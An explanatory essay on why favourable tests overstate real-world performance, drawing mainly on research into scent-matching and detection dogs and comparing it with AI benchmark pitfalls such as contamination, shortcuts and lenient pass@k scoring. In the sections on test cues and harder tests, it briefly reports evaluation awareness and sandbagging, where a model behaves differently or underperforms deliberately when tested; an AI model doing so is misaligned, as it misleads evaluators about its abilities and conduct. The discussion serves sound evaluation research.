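# Why a favourable test can overstate performance in realistic conditions

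## Test conditions, working conditions and what a score claims

A test is favourable when its conditions make success easier than in the situation people use it to predict. In the scent discrimination exercise of American Kennel Club (AKC) obedience trials, a dog picks out the one object its handler has just held from a group of similar ones. A court may instead have to decide whether a dog can match a stranger's trace from a crime scene to a suspect. Both tasks seem to involve telling people apart by smell, so people may treat success with the handler's object as evidence that a dog can match a stranger's trace.

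Courts have convicted people on such matches. Taslitz (1990), in *Does the Cold Nose Know*, described thousands of "dog scent lineups" in the United States and Europe, in which a dog sniffs an object from the crime scene and then a row of suspects, or of things they have touched. He found too little evidence of accuracy to justify their use in criminal trials. Twenty years later the highest criminal court in Texas acquitted Richard Winfrey, whose murder conviction rested almost entirely on a lineup held nearly three years after the killing. According to the Innocence Project's *Texas Murder Conviction Thrown Out, Dog-Scent Evidence Ruled Insufficient* (2010), the court ruled that such evidence could only support other evidence. Dogs may well be capable of the task, as *Rigorous Training of Dogs Leads to High Accuracy in Human Scent Matching-To-Sample* reports. Brisbin and Austad (1991), in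 *Testing the individual odour theory of canine olfaction*, first raised the doubt about what a test with the handler's scent can establish. They found that dogs with AKC training failed once the scent came from the handler's arm instead of his hand.

### What a score is evidence of

The AKC exercise is demanding on its own terms. Under the AKC's *Obedience Regulations*, a judge or steward handles eight objects and lays them out about six inches apart. The handler, facing away, puts their scent on a ninth by hand, and the judge adds it to the rest without touching it. The dog must bring back that object, then do the same with another. A dog choosing at random would be right one time in nine. The Utility Dog title requires qualifying scores at three trials, and therefore six correct choices, which a dog would have a one in 531,441 chance of making by guessing.

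So the dog is not guessing, but it may not have learned to recognise its handler as an individual. It may know only the smell of the handler's hands, go for the freshest scent on the floor, or pass over everything that smells of the judge. These habits earn the same marks in the ring as recognising individuals, but they would be of little use to a detective. A pass does little to show which the dog has learned, because its likelihood ratio (how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false) is close to one. Repeating the test doesn't help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, notes that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while covering too little of the ability in question.

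A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to measure and compare AI systems. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A single percentage score can stand for two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population. Neither figure measures performance on other kinds of questions, much less on everyday work. Applying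 a score to everyday work requires a separate argument that the work resembles the test, and adding more questions of the same kind does not provide one.

A result's external validity is the degree to which it holds outside the conditions of the test. A drug dog's score from a quiet warehouse has external validity for roadside stops if the dog finds drugs about as often beside moving traffic. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A bar-exam score is a doubtful measure of a language model's skill as a lawyer, because it is not a lawyer's job "to answer bar exam questions all day", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it in a remark quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025).

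The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks evaluators to decide first whether their claim concerns a criterion or a construct. Whether a dog finds cocaine in parked cars is a criterion, because a person can count the finds. Recognising individuals and reasoning are constructs. A count of successes supports a claim about a construct only with an argument about what else could have produced those successes.

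### Training material and test material

The training set is the examples a dog or model learns from, such as the photographs of healthy and diseased retinas that developers use to build a detector of eye disease. A held-out test set consists of examples that the developers keep back until the learning is over, such as every fifth photograph. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in training, such as photographs of new patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the test and actual use in the kinds of cases that occur, how often they occur, or how they relate to the right answer. This would happen if a clinic used the detector with an older camera and younger patients than those in the test.

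Holding examples back for testing guards against plain memorising but offers limited protection beyond that. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same artefact in both halves. Suppose the camera in the ward for severe cases prints a small mark in the corner of its retinal photographs. A model could learn the mark and score well on the held-out photographs without learning anything about retinas. The paper treats detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs as a sound measurement, since the disease leaves visible signs and specialists supplied the reference grading. It still calls for further evidence before a particular clinic lets such a system guide referrals.

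Evaluators can also make a held-out set less reliable by consulting it during tuning. If they try twenty phrasings of a prompt on it and report the best score, they have fitted the phrasing to the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and taking the final score from the rest, which nobody has looked at during tuning. It describes failure to keep the sets apart as among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of evaluation.

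### Two rates of success

A single percentage of right answers doesn't show which errors a dog or a model makes. In an invented example, a trainer sets out 250 bags, hides a target in 50 of them and notes where the dog alerts.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dog alerts | 45 | 10 |
| Dog passes over | 5 | 190 |
| Total | 50 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target present that the dog correctly reports, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the target that it correctly passes over, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Overall accuracy is 235 of 250, or 94%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a dog that never reported the target would have scored 80%. Sensitivity and specificity also describe the performance of a filter that picks out dangerous requests to a chatbot.

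To fill in such a table, somebody has to know where the targets are, and often nobody does under working conditions. These are the conditions in which people use a dog, a diagnostic test or an AI system (for AI systems, also called deployment). This lack of knowledge was part of the US Supreme Court's reasoning in a case about Aldo, a Florida drug dog. According to the extract in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Florida v. Harris* (2013), when a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, the officer does not search it, so the miss never enters the records. When the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be too well hidden, or they may be gone but have left an odour, so an apparent false alarm may not be an error. The court concluded that controlled tests measure a dog's reliability better than field records do. Certification after such a test can be enough to justify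 a search unless the defendant brings evidence against it.

This argument about counting errors is hard to fault, but the court largely did not address whether the counts carry over from a training yard to a roadside. According to the full opinion on FindLaw, Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo's training had covered enough kinds of places and included enough blind tests, but the justices declined to consider this because it had not been raised at trial. The opinion does acknowledge that unfamiliar conditions may weaken the case for trusting a particular alert.

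### Four ways in which a test can be favourable

A test may be easier than the work because it uses familiar material. The AKC dog searches for a scent it may have lived with for years, while a police dog must find a stranger's. A language model has a similar advantage when its training data contain the test questions or their answers. Evaluators call this contamination, and it may raise the model's score above what it would get on unseen questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk.

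A test can also overstate performance when every case is realistic but the mix of cases is easier than in practice. In the AKC ring the right object is always on the floor, so the dog never has to report that there is no match. In forensic work, as *Scent Identifications By Dogs (Canis Familiaris)* observes, the suspect may be innocent, in which case there is no match. A dog that always picks the nearest thing to a match could do very well in the ring but would implicate somebody in every line-up. The AI benchmark GPQA-Diamond mixes physics, biology and chemistry questions, and NIST found the chemistry questions particularly difficult for the 22 models it analysed. A chemist who relies on the overall score will probably expect too much of a model. Evaluators can correct for this by reweighting the results if they know the mix of cases in actual use.

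A test may also include help or cues that will be missing in use. A handler who knows where the trainer hid the drugs may slow down at that spot without meaning to, and the dog may respond to the handler. Blind testing guards against this. In a single-blind test the handler does not know where the target is, and in a double-blind test the evaluator does not know either. In AI testing, a cue that gives the right answer in the test but is absent or misleading in use is usually called a shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiple-choice questions, where a model can reach the correct option by a shortcut and so get an inflated score. Problems at work rarely come with a list of options that includes the right answer. Some cues affect conduct more than skill. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred,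 that it is being tested, and a model that behaves well because of it may behave differently in deployment.

Lenient scoring is the easiest to overlook because it leaves the task unchanged. Aldo's training logs had two possible marks for each day, and he always received the higher one, "satisfactorily". That mark alone cannot distinguish a dog that never alerts on an empty car from one that occasionally does. For language models, a common measure called pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but a user who accepts the first answer has only a 30% chance of getting a correct one. Whether this scoring is lenient depends on the work. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a programmer whose software automatically rejects bad code,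 but not for a patient asking about a dose.

### Tests that are harder than the work

The AKC exercise uses a scent that favours the dog, but its marking is strict. A dog fails if it picks one wrong object. If the handler has chosen to send the dog directly, without a sit first, it also fails if it needs a second command to fetch. A dog that can identify the scent perfectly may therefore fail for disobedience, and treating that result as a failure of smell would underestimate the dog's ability.

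People underestimate AI systems in similar ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. A company that hosts a model may also run it with faults or cost-saving measures that lower its scores. Bengio and colleagues also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere. Researchers have observed this in experiments.

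Evidence about the particular test and work is therefore needed to tell whether a score overstates or understates performance. Two features of one test can even affect the score in opposite directions. In the same test, a drug dog may do better because its handler knows the hiding places and worse because the warehouse is noisy and unfamiliar. Only a comparison with the dog's results at work will show which effect was larger.

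## Experiments on whether dogs recognise a familiar person's scent

Early experiments often used a dog's own master. In *Experiments on the Sense of Smell in Dogs* (1887), Romanes laid trails for a setter that had gone shooting with him for eight years. She could pick out his trail after eleven other men had trodden in his footprints. But she followed a stranger in Romanes's shooting boots just as eagerly, and she refused to follow Romanes when he wore a new pair. When he walked barefoot, she followed slowly and seemed unsure. Romanes concluded that she knew his trail by the smell his feet had given his boots. She also knew the smell of his body in the air, and ran straight to him from two hundred yards when only the top of his head showed above a ditch. If he had worn only his old boots in the tests, he could not have known that she was tracking the boots.

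In the 1920s L. Löhner, a physiologist at the University of Graz, tested a Doberman with blocks of wood. Tebrich, in *Human Scent and Its Detection*, a CIA article released in 1993, reports that the dog could identify a block that somebody had touched with one finger for a second or two. Löhner also believed that dogs recognise a scent component common to a person's whole body. He apparently never tested this on dogs, but inferred it from trailing dogs' ability to take a scent from any piece of clothing.

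In Tebrich's test, a Labrador called Skimmer sniffed a person's hand and then picked out that person's stick from several, even if the stick had touched only the person's armpit or hair. Tebrich ran each variation at least three times, which is not many. A dog guessing among four sticks has a 1 in 64 chance of being right three times in a row. Tebrich also doesn't mention whether the people in the room knew which stick was the right one.

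### Scent from the hand and scent from the arm

Brisbin and Austad tested three dogs trained for the AKC's scent exercise. The dogs could distinguish their handler's scent from the scent of strangers' hands when it came from his hand, but not when it came from the crook of his arm. Brisbin and Austad offered two explanations. There may be no individual human odour, only the odours of particular parts of particular people. Or an individual odour may exist, but dogs with standard training do not pick it out unprompted.

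These explanations have different consequences for the police. If people have no individual odour, no amount of training will teach a dog to match a burglar's sleeve to his hand, but if the dogs merely lacked the right training, better training could solve the problem. The experiment could not distinguish between the explanations, because the dogs would fail under either one. In both cases, Brisbin and Austad's conclusion holds that the failure calls police identifications into question unless the dogs used can be shown to make the kind of match that these three could not.

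A familiar handler should be an easy case, because the dog has had many chances to learn that the scents of this person's hands, sleeves and shoes go together. In *Scent-matching of olfactory samples via proxy by domestic dogs Canis lupus familiaris*, a dissertation on matching the scents of wild animals, McKay began the dogs' training with the handler's scent, assuming that its familiarity would make the task easier. If a dog cannot match the scents of a familiar person's hand and arm, there is little reason to trust it to match those of a stranger's hand and sleeve.

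The failure is weaker evidence about what dogs are capable of. These dogs had learned in the obedience ring to choose hand scent, so they may have recognised the smell of the arm without realising that it counted. Three dogs are also a very small sample for setting a limit on the species. Brisbin later went further. According to the University of Georgia's *Overestimating the canine touch*, he told *Fortune* magazine that dogs supposed to be very good at this "invariably" fail when he tests them, but the remark included no figures.

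Barbara Sommerville, of the veterinary school at Cambridge, and three colleagues replied in the same journal in 1993 with a two-page note, *The use of trained dogs to discriminate human scent*. The French police study *Rigorous Training of Dogs Leads to High Accuracy in Human Scent Matching-To-Sample* cites both the original paper and the reply to support the view that accuracy depends directly on the quality of a dog's training. Sommerville thought the case for police dogs was incomplete. In *Bitten evidence*, a letter to the *Independent* about a dog called Ben whose handler had vouched for him in court, she wrote that well-validated information on how police dogs train and perform would have made the handler's task easier. She hoped her group would soon supply it.

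### Dogs trained to match strangers

*Human Scent Matching Using Specially Trained Dogs* (Settle, Sommerville et al., 1994) reports a test of dogs under conditions like those of the Dutch and German police. The researchers collected more than 700 scent samples from men and women of many ages and trained seven dogs. Each dog sniffed a cloth that had touched an unspecified part of a person's body, then looked for the same person's scent among other cloths. The handler did not know where the matching cloth was. When choosing among cloths from six people, the dogs were right 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

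Three of the dogs then attempted the kind of match that Brisbin and Austad's dogs had failed to make. They had to match scent from various parts of a person's body to scent that the same person's hand had left on a steel tube, again with six people to choose from. They were right 85% of the time. This would be hard to do unless a person's hand and the rest of the body share something that a dog can smell. The result is therefore strong evidence against the first explanation for the 1991 result. It fits the second well, which is that dogs can make the connection but need to learn that it is wanted. Exactly what they connect is still unknown. Aviles-Rosa, Medrano and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, describe it as unclear what dogs perceive as human scent.

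Performance varied a good deal between dogs, and from day to day in the same dog, which the averages did not show. Settle recommended that police select dogs for aptitude and never rely on trials from a single dog. Some experts remained sceptical of line-ups altogether. Popular Science's *What the Cold Nose Knows* (2003) quoted one of them, Lawrence Myers, a scientist who had trained more than fifty detection dogs, as saying "we don't know what a dog is picking up on when it alerts".

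Much of the work on making line-ups more reliable came from the Netherlands. Adee Schoon and J. C. de Bruin published *The ability of dogs to recognize and cross-match human odours* in 1994, and the French police study credits them with the early development of the modern procedure. The dog is given a row of scent samples from the suspect and several other people, and sits or lies down at the one that matches the crime scene. If the suspect is innocent, the dog should walk past every sample, and Schoon tried to address the difficulty this creates. In her 1997 experiment, *Scent Identifications By Dogs (Canis Familiaris)*, four dogs compared the first scent with only one other. The dog went to the scented tube if both scents came from the same person, and to a blank tube beside it if they did not. This gave the dog an action to perform when the suspect was innocent, and a reason to perform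 it. The dogs recognised true matches about as often as working police dogs did in ordinary line-ups and were substantially better at rejecting false ones, but police forces never adopted the design.

A year later, Schoon (1998), in *First Assessment of the Reliability of an Improved Scent Identification Line-up*, kept the row of samples but added a check on whether each dog was able and willing to work that day. Six dogs and their handlers each took part in ten experiments, some with a guilty suspect and some with an innocent one. The check improved the results significantly. According to Ferry, Ensminger and colleagues (2019), in *Scent lineups compared across eleven countries*, Schoon calculated that the dogs were 13.6 times as likely to identify a guilty suspect as an innocent one, but only 2.6 times as likely to pass over an innocent suspect as a guilty one.

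These are likelihood ratios, so a match in this procedure was fairly strong evidence, but a failure to match was weak evidence. Ferry and colleagues interpret the first figure as meaning that one in every 13 or 14 positive identifications is false. That is roughly right if half of all suspects are guilty, but a larger proportion would be false if most suspects are innocent. The figures come from at most sixty experiments.

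In *Dogs Discriminate Identical Twins* (Pinc, Bartoš and colleagues, 2011), ten German shepherds from the Czech police made no mistakes in 600 line-ups using the scents of twin children, some of them identical. Dogs in earlier studies had done worse with identical twins. In 1955 the biologist Hans Kalmus found that dogs mistook one twin's scent for the other's when only one was present. In a later study by Harvey and colleagues, none of 13 bloodhounds did better than chance with identical twins who lived together. Pinc and colleagues think training explains the difference, because their dogs did line-ups as part of their police work.

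The blog First Nerve (2011) called the complete absence of errors "a little unusual". Even dogs that were right 99% of the time would complete 600 line-ups without a mistake only about once in 400 such experiments. The match was also easier than in most criminal cases. Twins are about as hard to tell apart as people can be, but each child had held a clean cotton square against the belly for twenty minutes, so the dogs were comparing scents from the same part of the body. They did not have to match a body scent to one left on an object such as a crowbar handle.

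### Ten years of French police records

The largest body of data comes from the French police unit at Écully, near Lyon. Sophie Marchal and colleagues, in the study already mentioned, analysed ten and a half years of training there. The dogs first learned to find sausage in a row of jars, then one human scent among clean cotton squares, and finally the right person among five of the same sex, age group and ethnicity. The whole programme took 18 to 20 months.

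After this initial training, the dogs' sensitivity rose from 70% to 85% over ten further periods of about 200 trials each. They gave eight false alarms in 18,127 trials. Marchal and colleagues argue that, given these results, police forces and courts should accept identifications by properly trained dogs as additional evidence. Ferry and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the French study, mention an experiment by Tadeusz Jezierski in which dogs did not become significantly more accurate with experience.

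The 85% combines easy and hard matches. The unit used "body scent", from cotton that a person had held for ten minutes, and "trace scent", from cotton wrapped up for at least an hour with an object or a piece of clothing. When both samples were of the same kind, the dogs improved with practice and reached about 90%. When the samples were of different kinds, the dogs scored 71 to 74% and did not improve significantly. Every match in the unit's criminal cases was of this mixed kind, because the police were comparing a trace from the scene with a person. The lower training figure is therefore the best predictor of casework. All eight false alarms occurred when the dog sniffed a trace and then searched among body scents, which was the arrangement in about 80% of criminal cases.

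Eight false alarms in 18,127 trials also makes the risk to an innocent suspect look smaller than it was. Most of those trials had a matching jar in the row, so they don't measure how often a dog will walk past a row that has none. Marchal and colleagues calculate specificity separately, and it was 98.4% in the second period. A dozen dogs would have run nearly 2,400 trials in that period. If every trial had counted towards specificity, even eight false alarms would have left it above 99.6%, so the trials without a match must have been far fewer. The false-alarm rate on them was still low, and it was zero in the last four periods.

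The unit also selected its dogs strictly. A dog could work on criminal cases only if it had given no false alarms over 200 trials, and on the day it had to get three practice line-ups right about 15 minutes beforehand. A dog with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each trial would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 without one, so the rule probably excluded careless dogs. The rule is a good one for a police force, but it means that the French figures describe dogs that have passed such a test, and a court cannot apply them to the dog of a handler who has no such rule.

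The handler did not know which jar was right and faced away while the dog searched, but the technician standing next to the handler had set out the jars and did know. Marchal and colleagues reason that the handlers could not have influenced the dogs because the dogs worked without them, but this does not rule out an unintended cue from the technician. Ferry and colleagues report that the French technician must avoid looking at the handler and is a stranger to the dog, which should reduce the risk.

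The criminal cases themselves cannot show how accurate the dogs were, because nobody independently knew the right answer. Marchal and colleagues report that identifications helped solve 120 of 435 cases, and that suspects often confessed when they heard of a match. Such confessions are not independent evidence that the dog was right. A clean record can also mislead. Ferry and colleagues describe an American handler who had performed over 1,000 line-ups and claimed that his dog had never been proven wrong, but DNA evidence later showed that one of those cases had ended in a wrongful conviction.

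Marchal and colleagues also report that dogs working on the same French case always agreed with one another, on both matches and misses. This is more agreement than the training results would suggest. Two dogs that each recognise 73% of true matches, independently of each other, would give the same answer about a guilty suspect only 61% of the time. Poor samples could explain the agreement, since every dog would fail to match a cloth with hardly any scent on it. But the dogs would also agree perfectly if they were responding to something in the room other than the scent, and it is impossible to tell from the case records which explanation is right.

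### How a dog can find the suspect without matching anything

A line-up can go wrong even if nobody gives the dog a cue. Suppose a row contains the scents of five police officers the dog has met in training and one suspect it has not. The dog can ignore the sample from the crime scene and lie down at the only unfamiliar smell. It will then pick the suspect every time, whether or not the suspect has ever been near the crime scene. Ferry and colleagues warn about this danger and use the term "pseudo-match-to-sample" for what can result when the same scents serve repeatedly as decoys (the samples from people other than the suspect).

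The remedy is to use only scents that are new to the dog, and many forces try to do this. In seven of the eleven countries that Ferry and colleagues surveyed, respondents said that all scents were new in training, certification and criminal cases. Two countries mixed new and re-used scents, and one country's respondent gave no information. In the United States, no rule applied and handlers often re-used decoys. The decoys were identified as police officers in ten American court cases, some of which involved line-ups of people with the officers in uniform. Ferry and colleagues consider some re-use inevitable even under strict rules, because a force soon runs out of suitable strangers.

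Most European forces also run control trials before the real one. In the Finnish procedure, the dog must first find a control person's scent twice in a row of scents that includes the suspect's as a decoy. This catches a dog that likes the suspect's smell. It is less effective against a dog that looks for a stranger's scent if the control person and the suspect are both strangers. Choosing at random between the two, such a dog would pass both control runs one time in four. The control person's scent is then removed, leaving the suspect as the only stranger in the row.

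Repetition can inflate scores in experiments for a similar reason. One of McKay's examiners objected that only the first run with a new target scent was independent evidence, since what the dog learned on that run would help it on later ones. McKay replied that the target changed at every session and that the dogs had relatively few runs with each. Every run also included a match, as in the AKC ring.

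### Matching a person to a trail outdoors

Police also use dogs for mantrailing, which means following one person's trail through places that other people have crossed. *Canine Olfaction*, a 2021 review, gives an average accuracy of 77.5% for dogs following human trails through busy city centres up to 48 hours later. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (Volmary, 2026) reports a very different result. Four strangers set off at the same time from a crossroads on a disused military site, each in a different direction. Fifteen to thirty minutes later, a dog sniffed a sock and had to choose the trail of the person it belonged to. In some trials the sock belonged to somebody who was not there, and the dog had to refuse all four trails. Neither the handler nor the person accompanying the search knew the correct response.

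Seventy dogs took part, and about 60% had passed at least part of a mantrailing examination. They were right in 18% of 94 trials, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the sock belonged to nobody present, they correctly refused only 11% of the time. Volmary then retested the dogs that had done well or shown some promise. Three of the twenty that came back succeeded, and none of the five in the third round did. Certified dogs did no better than the rest. Volmary attributes the higher scores in other field studies to easier conditions, such as very short or fresh trails, a known starting direction or incomplete blinding.

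The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the start of such a search as evidence against a particular person, but it is less informative about whether the dogs can tell people apart. In a separate test, only one person had walked away from the crossroads, so the dogs could not confuse that trail with someone else's, yet they set off in the right direction just 28% of the time, against 25% by chance. Volmary argues that the task was not too hard, since the trails were shorter and fresher than those in certification tests. But dogs that could not find the only trail may have failed the harder test for the same reason, and not because they confused one person's scent with another's.

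## Detection dogs tested blind, on new samples and in realistic searches

Dogs that search for drugs, explosives or disease have a different task from the dogs in scent line-ups. They learn a few target odours in training and give a signal, called an alert, when they detect one. An evaluator can hide a known target in any room or car, so researchers can change one condition of a test and see how the score changes.

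Many dogs leave service early, partly because they are inaccurate in the field, according to the review *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*. During a practice search, a trainer may give an approving nod when the dog is at the right spot, so that the handler rewards it at the right moment, but on the street the handler has to decide alone, according to *What affects a K9 teams success* (2018), an article from the United States Police Canine Association.

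### Cues from people who know the answer

The classic example of an animal answering from such cues is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans got 90 to 100% of questions right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when he did not. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realising it when the tapping reached the right number.

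Imperfect blinding almost hid how much Hans depended on seeing the questioner. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. Counted that way, Hans's score without seeing the questioner would have been about 53% instead of 24%.

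In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) looked for a similar effect in 18 law-enforcement dogs and their handlers, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target's location in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. One marked room and one unmarked room contained sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs.

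All 225 alerts the handlers reported were therefore wrong. Erowid's *False Alerts* reports that only 21 of the 144 searches produced no alert. In the marked rooms, handlers reported more alerts at the red paper than anywhere else. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, influenced the alerts more than the sausage and tennis balls that interested the dogs.

It is less clear what the dogs did, because an observer recorded alerts where the handlers reported them. Some dogs may have sat down at the red paper, and some handlers may have seen alerts that never happened. UC Davis quotes Lit as saying that researchers should repeat the study with video. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, perhaps because the handlers expected targets in every one. The experiment is good evidence that belief affects where handlers report alerts, but it cannot show how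 many of the 225 alerts they would still have reported if they had thought the rooms were empty.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, came closer to testing that, and gave handlers true information instead of false. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams (whose dogs find birch oil in competitions) searched three areas. The first two each contained one target and the third contained none. About half the handlers knew there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. The others knew only that there were three areas to search.

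In the third and last area, which was empty, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and the information made no significant difference. Eight informed sport handlers had already found both targets, so they had good reason to think the last area was empty, yet two of them called an alert there. Sport teams without the information searched the empty area for over a minute longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often. But the informed handlers said afterwards that they had expected a target in the third area as much as the others did. Many teams had missed a target earlier, which may have made them doubt that the area was empty.

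In a second experiment, 53 of the teams made one search while the evaluator watched and another while she faced a wall. Their accuracy was similar in both. The evaluator knew where the target was each time, so the comparison tested whether seeing her reactions helped the teams, and apparently it did not. DeChant and colleagues caution that she was a researcher familiar with unintentional cueing, and that a judge who wanted a dog to succeed might give more cues. The sample was also small. Among the 14 professional teams, a fall in accuracy from 94% to 72% would have meant only about three more failures.

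### Certification when nobody knows where the drugs are

A fall of that size did occur in a much larger set of results. *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* (Quigley-McBride and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of annual certification trials for drug dogs, with 667 first attempts by 133 teams. In single-blind trials, teams passed 94% of attempts at vehicle searches and 100% of attempts at luggage searches. In double-blind trials, where nobody present knew the number of targets, they passed 72% and 88%.

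The Behaviorist Book Club, a site for behaviour analysts, interprets the drop as showing that handlers had been picking up cues from the evaluators. This is plausible, and it would fit the results of DeChant and colleagues if ordinary evaluators give away more than a trained researcher does. But the pass rates alone cannot establish it. A search is harder when the handler doesn't know the number of targets, even if nobody gives any cues, because the handler has to decide when to stop. Pass rates could also fall if the dogs were tired during the double-blind trials, or if the hiding places were more difficult. Only trials in random order, with equally difficult hiding places, would rule out these last two explanations.

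Lack of practice may also be part of the explanation. Many teams that failed their first double-blind trial passed on a second attempt, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that more practice could easily remedy some of the weakness. But some of these teams would have passed the second time by chance. If every team had a 72% chance of passing any double-blind vehicle search, 72% of those that failed one would pass the next without having improved.

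For a police force, the single-blind result was a poor guide, whatever the cause. It suggested that about one vehicle search in 17 would fail, but more than one in four failed under double-blind conditions. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* argues that only a double-blind test truly reflects operations, since nobody at a real search knows where the target is. In a survey by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, 20 handlers generally agreed that double-blind trials were harder but more realistic.

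Real searches also turn up nothing most of the time. This reduces the share of alerts that are correct even if the dog behaves as it did in the test, and it may also change how handlers behave. Fred Helfers, who has run double-blind certifications for years, rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs. KUNR (2017) reports that this sometimes produces several searches in a row with no drugs, and that some new teams failed such a sequence. Helfers thought these handlers could not stop expecting drugs to be there. They kept their dogs working at a car after one or two circuits should have been enough, and may have seen alerts that did not happen.

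This is one evaluator's recollection, but some of DeChant and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Professional teams gave false alerts in 15% of searches in each area with a target and in 40% of searches in the empty one, although with only 20 teams the difference could be due to chance. Among sport teams, false alerts came on average about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. A test that always includes a target, as the AKC's does, would not show whether a team gives more false alerts when there is nothing to find.

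### Samples the dog has met before

Blind testing does not stop a dog from recognising individual samples. In a double-blind trial published in 2014, Elliker and colleagues tested dogs that had learned to respond to several urine samples from men with prostate cancer. Moser, Bizo and Brown report in *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* (2019) that the dogs failed to detect the disease in new samples. The dogs may have remembered which samples earned a reward instead of learning the smell of the disease.

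New samples do not protect against every shortcut, however. *Working Dogs*, a journal editorial, describes how Guest and colleagues investigated a sharp fall in the performance of their medical detection dogs. They found that a small difference in how the urine was processed had helped the dogs during early training. Some samples had been tested with a dipstick (a chemical test strip) and others had not. If a clinic used dipsticks only for sick patients, new samples would contain the same cue, like the camera's mark on the retinal photographs.

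Explosives dogs have a related difficulty because trainers often use pure chemicals, unlike bomb-makers. Moser and colleagues describe an experiment with 15 dogs trained to find pure ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of many home-made bombs. The dogs were right 67% of the time with fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, 73% when it was mixed with soil and 69% when mixed with aluminium flakes. In another study, dogs trained with pure TNT did not successfully transfer that training to real TNT from various sources.

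More practice with the same sample may make this worse. Animals respond less to a smell the more it differs from the one they learned, and experiments with other species suggest that this decline gets steeper with more training on a single sample. A dog could therefore get better at detecting its trainer's sample while becoming less likely to respond to a bomb.

Varied training can help dogs recognise new samples. Four dogs were better at finding an explosive ingredient in unfamiliar mixtures after they had trained with several mixtures containing it. Moser and colleagues also mention a dog that recognised the droppings of unfamiliar otters after training with only two variations. But a dog can generalise too far. Cocaine and snapdragons give off the same main odour compound, methyl benzoate, but a drug dog should ignore the flowers.

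### A larger amount and a different handler

Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, investigated an incident in which two certified dogs sniffed an abandoned bag in a field and failed to alert to the 13 kg of explosive inside, apparently a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. The dogs' agency regularly trained with 30 g of such a mixture, less than 1/400 of the amount in the bag, and seldom used more because of safety rules.

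All seven of the agency's dogs then searched four bags in an open field. Every dog alerted to a bag containing the usual 30 g sample, but only two alerted to the 13 kg, so the unfamiliar setting probably did not cause the misses. Those two dogs also alerted to at least one bag with no explosive in it, so they may have been guessing. The agency next put 30 g of the confiscated explosive in one of five boxes, and the dogs found it in 10 of 14 trials. The unfamiliar mixture may therefore have caused some difficulty, but the amount seems to have caused more. Even after the dogs had trained with 30 g of the confiscated explosive until they were proficient, only three of the seven responded to the 13 kg without further training. The dogs improved after practising with the large amount.

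Aviles-Rosa and colleagues cite research in which dogs spontaneously recognised an odour only if its concentration had changed by no more than tenfold. A large change can also make a substance smell different, at least to people. If a dog has trained for years with a tiny amount of an explosive, an evaluator who hides that amount may think the test is strict, even though the dog would miss a suitcase full of the same explosive.

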